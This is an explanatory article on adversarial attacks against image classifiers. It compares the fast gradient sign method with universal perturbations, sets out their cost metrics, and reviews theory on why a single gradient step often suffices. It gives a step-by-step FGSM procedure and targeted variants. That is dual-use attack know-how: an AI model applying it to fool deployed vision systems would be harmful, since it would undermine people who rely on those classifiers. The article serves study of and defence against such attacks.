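# Fast Gradient-Sign Attacks and Universal Perturbations: What It Costs to Fool a Classifier on One Image or on a Whole Dataset

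## What is an adversarial example, and how is the cost of an attack counted?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a picture that an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) labels "whale". Adding a perturbation, a pattern of pixel changes that a person can hardly see, changes the label to "turtle".

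Attackers can compute a new perturbation for each picture or find one that works on many. Of the single-image attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the least computation, needing only one gradient per picture. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the model's label on most pictures. Finding it usually takes thousands of gradients, but anyone who has it can apply it to a new picture by adding it to the pixels. Which attack takes less computation therefore depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to perturb and whether one counts the gradients used to find the universal pattern.

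### Images, losses and gradients

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and listed in order they form a vector, x. A neural-network classifier is a function that takes this vector and returns one score per class. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), a final step called softmax converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. The predicted label, k(x), is the class with the largest probability. The function also depends on the network's parameters, θ, which are fixed after training.

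The loss, J(θ, x, y), is a single number that measures how badly the output fits a label y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

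To know whether to raise or lower each pixel value, the attacker needs the input gradient, ∇ₓJ. This is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. An entry of +0.001 means that raising the value by 1 raises the loss by roughly 0.001, and an entry of −0.001 means that raising it by 1 lowers the loss by roughly the same amount.

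Backpropagation computes every entry of the gradient together, which avoids having to nudge one pixel value at a time and rerun the network over 150,000 times. A forward pass runs the network from image to loss and stores the intermediate results, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the whole gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a usual multiple of about four to five. In a small test in the 2015 survey, on a physics formula with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula itself, and nudging the variables one by one took almost 29 times as long. The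 method's main drawback is the memory needed to store the intermediate results.

### How large is a small change?

The size of a perturbation δ is commonly measured by its ℓ∞ norm or its ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget, ε, is the largest norm the perturbation may have. When a paper doesn't specify the norm, ε usually limits the ℓ∞ norm.

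With ε = 2, a red value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122, and with ε = 10, anything from 110 to 130. The largest shifts are about 0.8% and 3.9% of the full range. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budgets as 2/255 and 10/255. Values near the ends of the scale have less room to change. For example, a value of 250 can rise by only 5 before it reaches the maximum.

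The two norms can disagree sharply about which of two perturbations is the larger, as a little arithmetic for a 224 × 224 colour image shows:

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 2 | 2 | about 776 |
| Every value changes by 10 | 10 | about 3,880 |
| Every value changes by about 5.2 | about 5.2 | 2,000 |
| One value changes from 0 to 255 | 255 | 255 |

The last row is very large by the first measure and very small by the second, which matters when papers report in different norms. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) sets limits of 10 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm for its universal patterns. The average image in its validation set had norms of about 250 and 50,000, so each limit is about 4% of the average image's norm. The limits are still not interchangeable, because a pattern that changes every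 value by 10 has an ℓ2 norm almost twice the ℓ2 limit.

There is a decent argument for the ℓ∞ norm, at least at the smallest budgets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an image with 8 bits per value discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and that a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences smaller than the precision of its input. A budget of 10 is well above that limit, so the claim that nobody would notice the change is based on looking at the pictures. Carlini and Wagner, who use three norms, concede that none of them perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

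### One image, or a distribution of images

For a single image x with correct label y, the attacker's problem is:

find δ that makes J(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attacker raises the loss to get a wrong label. A higher loss usually produces one, but a perturbation can raise the loss and still leave the correct class with the highest score. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead. Some methods look for the smallest δ that changes the label at all. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, treats fixed-budget and smallest-perturbation attacks as separate families, because a success rate at one budget can't be compared directly with a median perturbation size.

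The universal problem concerns a distribution of images, μ, such as all natural photographs. In the formulation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with the symbols adapted, it is:

find one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that k(x + δ) ≠ k(x) with probability at least 1 − δ₀, for x drawn from μ.

Here δ₀ is the largest share of failures the attacker will accept. If δ₀ = 0.2, the pattern must change at least 80% of labels.

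In the single-image problem the attacker chooses δ after seeing the image x, so δ can depend on x, whereas in the universal problem the attacker must choose one δ in advance for all images. At equal budget, the universal problem is never easier, because any universal perturbation that changes an image's label is also a valid single-image perturbation for that image. The best possible set of separate perturbations therefore changes at least as many labels as the best possible universal one. Real attacks are not the best possible, so a crude single-image method can do worse than a carefully computed universal perturbation.

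### Changed labels and lost accuracy

Only the first problem uses the correct label y. The second compares the model's output on the altered picture with its output on the clean one. The fooling rate does not depend on the correct label either, since it is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not the original prediction was right. Accuracy compares predictions with the correct labels, so a fooling rate of 90% does not mean that accuracy has dropped by 90 points.

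The fooling rate can be much higher than the loss of accuracy, as it is for CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and its standard contest version has 1,000 classes. *DeepFool*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, gives CaffeNet's error on clean images as 42.6%, so its accuracy is 57.4% and can fall by at most 57.4 points. A universal perturbation with ε = 10 changes CaffeNet's label on 93.3% of validation images. If none of the originally wrong labels becomes right, between 0 and 6.7% of the images are still classified correctly, and accuracy falls by between 50.7 and 57.4 points. Much of the remaining fooling rate comes from images whose label changed from one wrong class to another.

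Papers on single-image attacks often report a third figure, the error rate on perturbed images, which includes images the model would have got wrong anyway. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the most favourable attack needs no change on 20% of images.

Random noise can change some of a classifier's labels, so the fooling rate does not start from zero. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) includes a baseline of random noise with values between −10 and 10, which changed between 8.4% and 12.9% of labels on six ImageNet networks. A universal pattern limited to the same range with a fooling rate of 15% would be hardly better than noise. A low fooling rate also doesn't mean that a model is useful, since a model that gives every picture the same label has a fooling rate of exactly zero.

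### Five kinds of cost

A **gradient evaluation** is one forward and one backward pass for one image. It is a better unit than the iteration because some attacks make several passes per iteration, and others restart from new points or tune their own settings as they run. In their benchmark, Cinà and colleagues allow each attack 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, or 1,000 gradient evaluations for an attack that makes one of each per step. One implementation of DeepFool made 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes, because the method compares the gradients of several classes at every step. FGSM needs only one gradient for a given perturbation size, but it used 40 forward and 20 backward passes because the benchmark also searched for the smallest size at which it worked.

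The number of passes does not determine an attack's running time. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, two iterative gradient-sign attacks from different software libraries each made about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but one took 692 seconds and the other took 282.

A single-image attack needs only the image being attacked. A universal perturbation is normally computed from a collection of images, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images for their main results. For an attacker without suitable images, the need for them can be a harder limit than computing power.

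Here, a **query** is an input that the attacker submits to the target model to read its output. (Cinà and colleagues use the word for any forward or backward pass.) How much queries matter depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients on their own machine. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradients, and may only be able to submit images and read the labels or confidence scores. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the white-box attacker more broadly, as someone who also knows the training data, and places a range of grey-box cases between the two. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries take little computation, but the model's owner can log, limit or charge for each one.

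A single-image attack can't begin until the image exists, so its computing time matters when the attack is live. Someone altering video at 30 frames per second has about 33 milliseconds for each frame, and in the *DeepFool* timings FGSM took 80 milliseconds per image on the GoogLeNet network with a modest graphics card. Current hardware is far faster, but FGSM still needs a gradient for each image. A universal perturbation is computed in advance, so applying it to an image takes only 150,528 additions.

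**Size of the perturbation.** Larger perturbations are easier to see. Size is on the list because attackers can trade it against the other items. An attack that computes few gradients can often make up for a poorly chosen direction by using a larger perturbation, so comparing two attacks by their gradient counts is fair only when they have the same size limit and similar success rates.

### The slow optimiser

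The first adversarial examples for deep networks were expensive. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave them their name and found them with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that builds up an estimate of a function's curvature from a series of gradients. They looked for an image x′ close to x that the network would assign to a chosen wrong class l. As Carlini and Wagner restate it, the method minimises

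c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + loss for class l at x′,

while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. The constant c sets how much closeness counts against success, and nobody knows the right value in advance. The method therefore tries one value of c, runs the whole optimisation, adjusts c and runs it again, until it has the closest adversarial example it can find. Each run takes many gradients. (Szegedy and colleagues were not alone. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, reached a gradient-based attack independently, and NIST traces adversarial examples for linear spam filters back to 2004.)

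*DeepFool* compares the running times of L-BFGS and FGSM on a 2015 laptop. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds per image and FGSM took 20 milliseconds. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds and FGSM took 180 milliseconds. However, the L-BFGS perturbations on the CIFAR-10 network were about a fifth as long as those of FGSM.

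An attack that takes 4 seconds per image is fast enough for fooling a classifier on a few pictures, but too slow for defending one. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that training a network on adversarial examples could help it somewhat, but the network changes as it trains, so the attack must run repeatedly to produce new examples. A single pass through the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, would take nearly three days at 4 seconds per image and 20 minutes at 20 milliseconds. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that such training had not been practical because the attack took so much computation, and they proposed the fast gradient sign method partly to solve this problem.

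## How does the fast gradient sign method work, and why can one gradient be enough?

FGSM is fast because it needs only one gradient, which it uses to build a linear approximation of the loss around the image. It then solves exactly for the perturbation that maximises this approximation within the allowed size, whereas L-BFGS improves a perturbation over many runs of an optimiser. Whether the FGSM perturbation fools the network depends on how accurate the approximation remains between the original image and the perturbed one.

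### From the loss to the sign of the gradient

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) at the original image. For a small perturbation δ,

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where n is the number of pixel values. The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, which means the attacker can also choose each δᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. If gᵢ is zero, the choice makes no difference and FGSM leaves the value alone. The whole perturbation is therefore

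δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

which Goodfellow and colleagues write with η in place of δ. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm.

Suppose that three pixel values have gradient entries of +0.003, −0.001 and +0.0002, and that ε = 2. FGSM changes them by +2, −2 and +2, for a predicted rise of 2 × 0.0042 = 0.0084. The third value hardly affects the loss but still changes by the full amount, because ε limits each value separately and changing the third less would not allow a larger change to the first. Under an ℓ2 limit, changing some values less does allow larger changes to others. The best perturbation of Euclidean length ε uses the same single gradient g and is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which makes the largest changes where the gradient is largest.

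Taking signs also discards the gradient's overall size. When a network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the loss is close to zero and the gradient entries are tiny, but their signs are just as usable. However, if the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, every entry can become zero, and FGSM then leaves the image unchanged.

### The algorithm line by line

1. Choose a budget ε, an image x and a label y.
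2. Run the network forward on x and compute the loss J(θ, x, y).
3. Run the backward pass to get the gradient g.
4. Replace each entry of g with +1, −1 or 0, according to its sign.
5. Multiply the result by ε and add it to x.
6. Clip the new image: raise any value below 0 to 0 and lower any value above 255 to 255.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the one gradient evaluation, and the rest is simple arithmetic. Checking whether the attack worked takes one more forward pass.

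*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives a rule that clips each pixel value to the valid range and to within ε of the original. A single FGSM step of size ε can't move a value further than ε, so only the valid range matters. Clipping to that range makes FGSM somewhat less effective in very bright and very dark parts of an image.

The original formula uses the correct label for y. An attacker who doesn't know it can use the label the network predicts, which is the same whenever the network is right. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, recommend the predicted label because they found that a network trained on FGSM examples could classify such examples more accurately than clean images, an effect they call label leaking. They argue that a single step computed from the correct label is a simple, predictable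 transformation, so the network can learn to recover the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when they built the examples without using the correct label. An evaluation with the original formula can therefore make a network look more resistant than it is. A small drawback of using the predicted label is that, on an image the network already gets wrong, raising the loss for the wrong label may produce the right one.

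For a targeted attack towards a class t, the attacker computes the loss for t and takes the step that lowers it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)).

A common choice of t is the class the network gives the lowest probability. ImageNet contains many similar classes, so an untargeted attack can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues applied the one-step version with this target to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 30.8% at ε = 2 and 27.2% at ε = 4. These figures measure only lost accuracy, not how often the network labeled an image as t.

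### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

Logistic regression is a classifier with two classes and no hidden layers. It computes a score s = w·x + b, where w contains one weight per input and b is a constant. It then converts the score into a probability for the positive class, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With labels y = +1 and y = −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)).

The gradient of this loss is −y · σ(−ys) · w. Since σ(−ys) is always positive, the signs of the gradient are −y · sign(w) for every image of the class. The loss rises whenever ys falls. Because ys is a linear function of the image, a perturbation within the budget can lower it by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Ignoring clipping, FGSM lowers ys by exactly this amount, so no attack with the same budget can do better, however many gradients it uses.

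Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and one perturbation usually can't align with all of them, so even on a linear model FGSM only approximates the best attack.

### Why many small changes add up

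One example is a logistic regression model with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, in which every weight is +0.1 or −0.1. The model gives one image of the positive class a score of +2, which is a probability of 0.88 for the correct class. The attack can change each input by at most ε = 0.05, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale.

FGSM lowers each input with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each input with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Together, the 1,000 changes lower it by 5, from +2 to −3, and the probability of the correct class falls from 0.88 to 0.05.

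Suppose instead the attacker changes every input by the same 0.05 but chooses the signs at random. Each change still moves the score by 0.005, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The score typically moves by a total of 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16, which leaves the probability between roughly 0.86 and 0.90. The label changes only if the score falls by more than 2, which is over 12 times the typical movement and has a chance below 1 in 10³⁴.

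In general, if the weights have an average absolute size of m, FGSM moves the score by εmn. Random signs typically move it by about εm√n if the weights are similar in size. Knowing the signs therefore makes the change about √n times larger, which is 28 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, 32 in the example and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. To have the same typical effect on a linear score for a colour image of that size, random noise would need an ε hundreds of times larger.

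The attack can succeed even if some of the signs are wrong. If a fraction p of the signs in the example are correct, the score moves by 5 × (2p − 1), so 70% is enough to bring it to zero. This tolerance matters for real networks because the gradient changes as the attacker changes the image, making some of the signs computed at the start wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training with random noise would protect a network against FGSM. They used a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Trained without noise, it misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε gave an error rate of 86.2%, and training with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε gave 90.4%. Neither kind of noise helped much, as the arithmetic above suggests, since random noise almost never comes close to the FGSM direction.

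Many parts of a deep network are nearly linear, although the whole network is not. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the scores of a network built from them are exactly linear in the image, so their gradients stay constant. Designers chose such units because they make networks easier to train, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this choice also makes networks too linear to resist a perturbation designed for a linear model.

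### How well it worked

Their original results, from 2014, are error rates on FGSM examples:

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The three budgets can't be compared directly because the datasets' pixel values are scaled differently. On MNIST, where values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.25 corresponds to 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, and anyone can see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this budget by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper and that people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε is about a fifth of a standard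 deviation. The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.007. That is about one step on the 0 to 255 scale after the network's own conversion of pixel values, which is too small to see. However, the demonstration used a single photograph, so it doesn't show how often the attack works.

Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM produced an error rate of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets (ε) from 2 to 32. One gradient was enough for most images even at ε = 2, but a budget 16 times larger added at most six points. If the loss were linear over this range, the larger budget would have raised it 16 times as much. The levelling off suggests that the gradient at the original image is a good guide for changes of a few units per pixel but a poor one for larger changes. In their physical-world experiments, Kurakin and colleagues raised ε to 128. Accuracy stayed roughly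 level until ε = 32 and then fell slowly to almost zero, by which point people could not recognise the pictures either.

More recent architectures are vulnerable too. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) includes a test on a vision transformer, a type of network that splits an image into patches and processes them together. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.28% on clean images, 22.58% after FGSM with ε = 8/255 and 12.67% with ε = 64/255. With ten classes, guessing would score about 10%. (The results table describes its budgets as limits on the ℓ1 norm. For FGSM they only make sense as ℓ∞ limits, because a total change of 8/255 spread over 150,528 values would have no noticeable effect.)

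### A proof for random networks

Experiments show that one gradient is often enough, and Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove it for a simple class of networks. Such a network takes an input x with d values, passes it through k hidden units and outputs one number:

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)].

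Here ψ is the activation function, such as the ReLU. Each aᵢ is randomly +1 or −1, and each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1. The sign of f(x) is the label. The input has length √d, so its values have a typical size of 1.

The theorem concerns a single step along the gradient of f, in whichever direction moves the output towards zero. With high probability, a step of roughly constant length changes the sign of f. The image has length √d, so the step is shorter than the image by a factor of about √d. At d = 150,528, a step of length 1 is about 0.26% of the image's length, although the constants in the theorem could make the required step several times longer.

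The proof depends on the sizes of three quantities.

- **The output.** f(x) is a sum of k terms with random signs, divided by √k. Terms with random signs mostly cancel, as in the worked example, and their sum has a typical size of √k. The output therefore has a roughly constant size, however many inputs and hidden units there are.
- **The gradient.** It is also a sum of k terms with random signs, divided by √k, and each term is a multiple of a vector of length about 1. By the same reasoning, its length is roughly constant.
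- **The change in the gradient.** For a smooth activation function, moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gradient at the starting point is therefore almost the same as the gradient at the end of the step.

If the output is 0.8 and the gradient has length 0.7, moving against the gradient lowers the output by about 0.7 per unit of distance, so a step slightly longer than 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 takes it below zero. With d = 150,528, the gradient changes by about 0.3% of its length over that step, again ignoring constants and logarithms, so recomputing it would gain the attacker almost nothing.

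ReLU networks need a separate argument, because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues bound the probability that a given unit switches when the input moves a distance R. The bound is about R · √(2 log d / d), which for R = 1 and d = 150,528 is 1.3%. Some units do switch, but too few to turn the gradient far. (The proof for ReLUs would also work with a step in a direction that does not depend on the input.)

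They also simulated 100 random networks with 100 random inputs each. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, one gradient step changed the sign in every case. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, but the deeper ones needed more inputs and wider layers to reach 100%.

The theorem's most important limit is that it assumes random weights, so it describes an untrained network, which has not learned any correct labels for an attack to change. It also covers only networks with two layers of weights, and for ReLUs the width must be somewhat more than d but well below exponential in d.

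The step is also an ℓ2 step along the gradient itself, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. That difference is probably minor. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) shows that the entries of a random two-layer network's gradient behave almost like independent normally distributed numbers. With such a gradient, a sign step changes a linear function about 80% as much as a gradient step of the same Euclidean length. The bound on the change in the gradient holds in every direction, so a sign step about 25% longer should have the same effect.

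### Deeper, wider and trained networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. The relative size of the step still shrinks like 1/√d, but the constant in front can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The proof treats narrow layers specially because once two nearby images have passed through a layer of, say, 100 units, they can differ in at most 100 dimensions from there on, which limits how much the gradient of the rest of the network can vary between them.

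The theorem holds only if the number of layers is limited. Bartlett and colleagues also show that a random ReLU network whose depth grows fast enough with d can compute a nearly constant function. A small perturbation then can't change the label, but this is hardly a defence, because a completely different image can't change it either.

Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on the network's width and allowed a much broader range of activation functions. Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear in a whole neighbourhood of the image, but theirs requires this only along the gradient, the direction in which the attack moves. A network can therefore be quite irregular in other directions and still be vulnerable to a single step.

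Trained networks are harder to analyze than random ones, and Bartlett and colleagues left that case open. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) addresses part of it by studying lazy training, in which the weights stay so close to their random starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. The paper proves that a single gradient step on the input still changes the prediction of such a network if the network is wide but not excessively so. The result would hold even after adversarial training if the weights stayed close enough to their starting values. The weights of practical image classifiers generally move further than this, so the evidence for those classifiers is still experimental.

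### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples. Until then, the leading suggestion was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear and that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered throughout the space of images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A single straight step would be unlikely to land in such a pocket. Goodfellow and colleagues tracked a maxout network's class scores as they moved an image of one digit along the FGSM direction. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes, so the adversarial examples filled a continuous region, at least along that line.

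Their other evidence was that a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. If different networks learn similar, nearly linear functions from the same data, they should also make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a maxout network and tested a linear softmax classifier on them. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near particular points and is far from linear. The researchers concede that linearity does not explain all the shared mistakes.

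The RBF network resisted the attack only in a limited sense. It misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples on MNIST, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A system that ignored low-confidence answers would avoid most of these errors but still fail to read the digits.

#### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a change in the score that grows with n does not show that high-dimensional models are vulnerable. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, the score w·x on the clean image also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of the change to the score stays the same. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate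 of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of digits took perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, both lengths come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with about fifty times as many pixels.

More dimensions do make the attack easier in the theorems on random networks, because the clean score grows more slowly there than in a trained digit classifier. Random weights have no particular relation to the image, so the clean score grows only like √n, and the perturbation's effect, which grows like n, overtakes it. A trained classifier's weights match the shapes of the digits, and enlarging a digit mostly duplicates its existing pixels, so the clean score grows like n too. The number of dimensions therefore explains why an aligned perturbation is so much more effective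 than noise, but it doesn't by itself explain why the clean score is small enough to overturn, since the worked example above assumed a score of 2.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples, which shows that linear behaviour is not sufficient to produce them. The images were 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted all the pixels on the right equally. Following its gradient from an image with a black right half turns that half grey at the boundary and then white, so the image then truly belongs to the other class.

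In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary without affecting accuracy much, but this brings the boundary very close to the images. In one of their calculations, the variance along the tilted direction is a millionth of the variance across it, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. They link strong tilting to overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training images, and show that stronger regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler solutions) reduces tilting in linear classifiers.

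Boundary tilting explains why the boundary can be close to the images, which the linear argument assumed. It is also compatible with FGSM, because a tilted boundary can be flat, and in that case the gradient at the image points straight across it.

Other work uses geometry alone to reach the same conclusion about distance. On a high-dimensional sphere, for instance, if each of two classes takes up a fixed share of the surface, almost every point is close to the boundary between them. Montanari and Wu point out that this explains why adversarial examples are so common but not why an attack as simple as FGSM finds them. A nearby boundary could still be very hard to find, but local linearity makes one gradient enough to find it.

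#### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. In the two-class case, with labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker applies the worst perturbation within the budget. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is non-robust. The score in the worked example may be non-robust even if it predicts the class well on clean images, because it is typically about 2 and an attacker who can move it by 5 can reverse its sign.

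Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, including patterns that people can't see. To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image with a 100-step attack so that a standard network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

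With randomly chosen new labels, the network correctly classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to misclassify ordinary images. The network still classified 43.7% correctly. The adversarial perturbations must therefore have contained information that helps classify ordinary images, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are only a product of overfitting.

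The account also explains why perturbations work across networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the success of FGSM supports the linearity explanation, but they consider that explanation insufficient. Some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and making classifiers less linear has not made them more robust. These findings are evidence against linearity as the cause of all adversarial examples, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that one gradient is often enough to find an adversarial example on an ordinary network. Montanari and Wu also consider non-robust features compatible with approximate linearity.

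Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to cover every case either. They cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

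#### Superposition

A newer explanation is based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that features share neurons and interfere with one another. A small change to the input could then exploit the interference between many features at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this may be a major cause of adversarial examples or even the main one. In small artificial models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only whether adversarial training changed superposition, and found that it did. That leaves open whether superposition causes the vulnerability of full-size networks or merely changes along with it. *Adversarial Attacks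 Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links vulnerability to this interference, using artificial models and public datasets. Gorton and Lewis say that researchers still do not agree on the basic mechanism.

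## What do more gradient steps buy on a single image?

FGSM computes one gradient at the original image and uses it for the whole step to the edge of the budget. Other single-image attacks recompute the gradient as the image changes. Some of these, like FGSM, are designed to maximize the loss within a fixed budget, while others are designed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

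A few extra gradient steps make an attack that often fools an ordinary network succeed almost every time. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked the ImageNet network Inception v3 with ε = 16, stepping towards the least likely class. One step gave an error rate of 69.6%, and two steps gave 86.3%. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) used ten steps and half that perturbation budget on an ImageNet ResNet-34, and changed the label on 99.6% of the images it had classified correctly.

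### A random start and one step

The cheapest variation on FGSM still needs only one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues move the image a small random distance before computing it:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), where z is random noise,

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′, y)).

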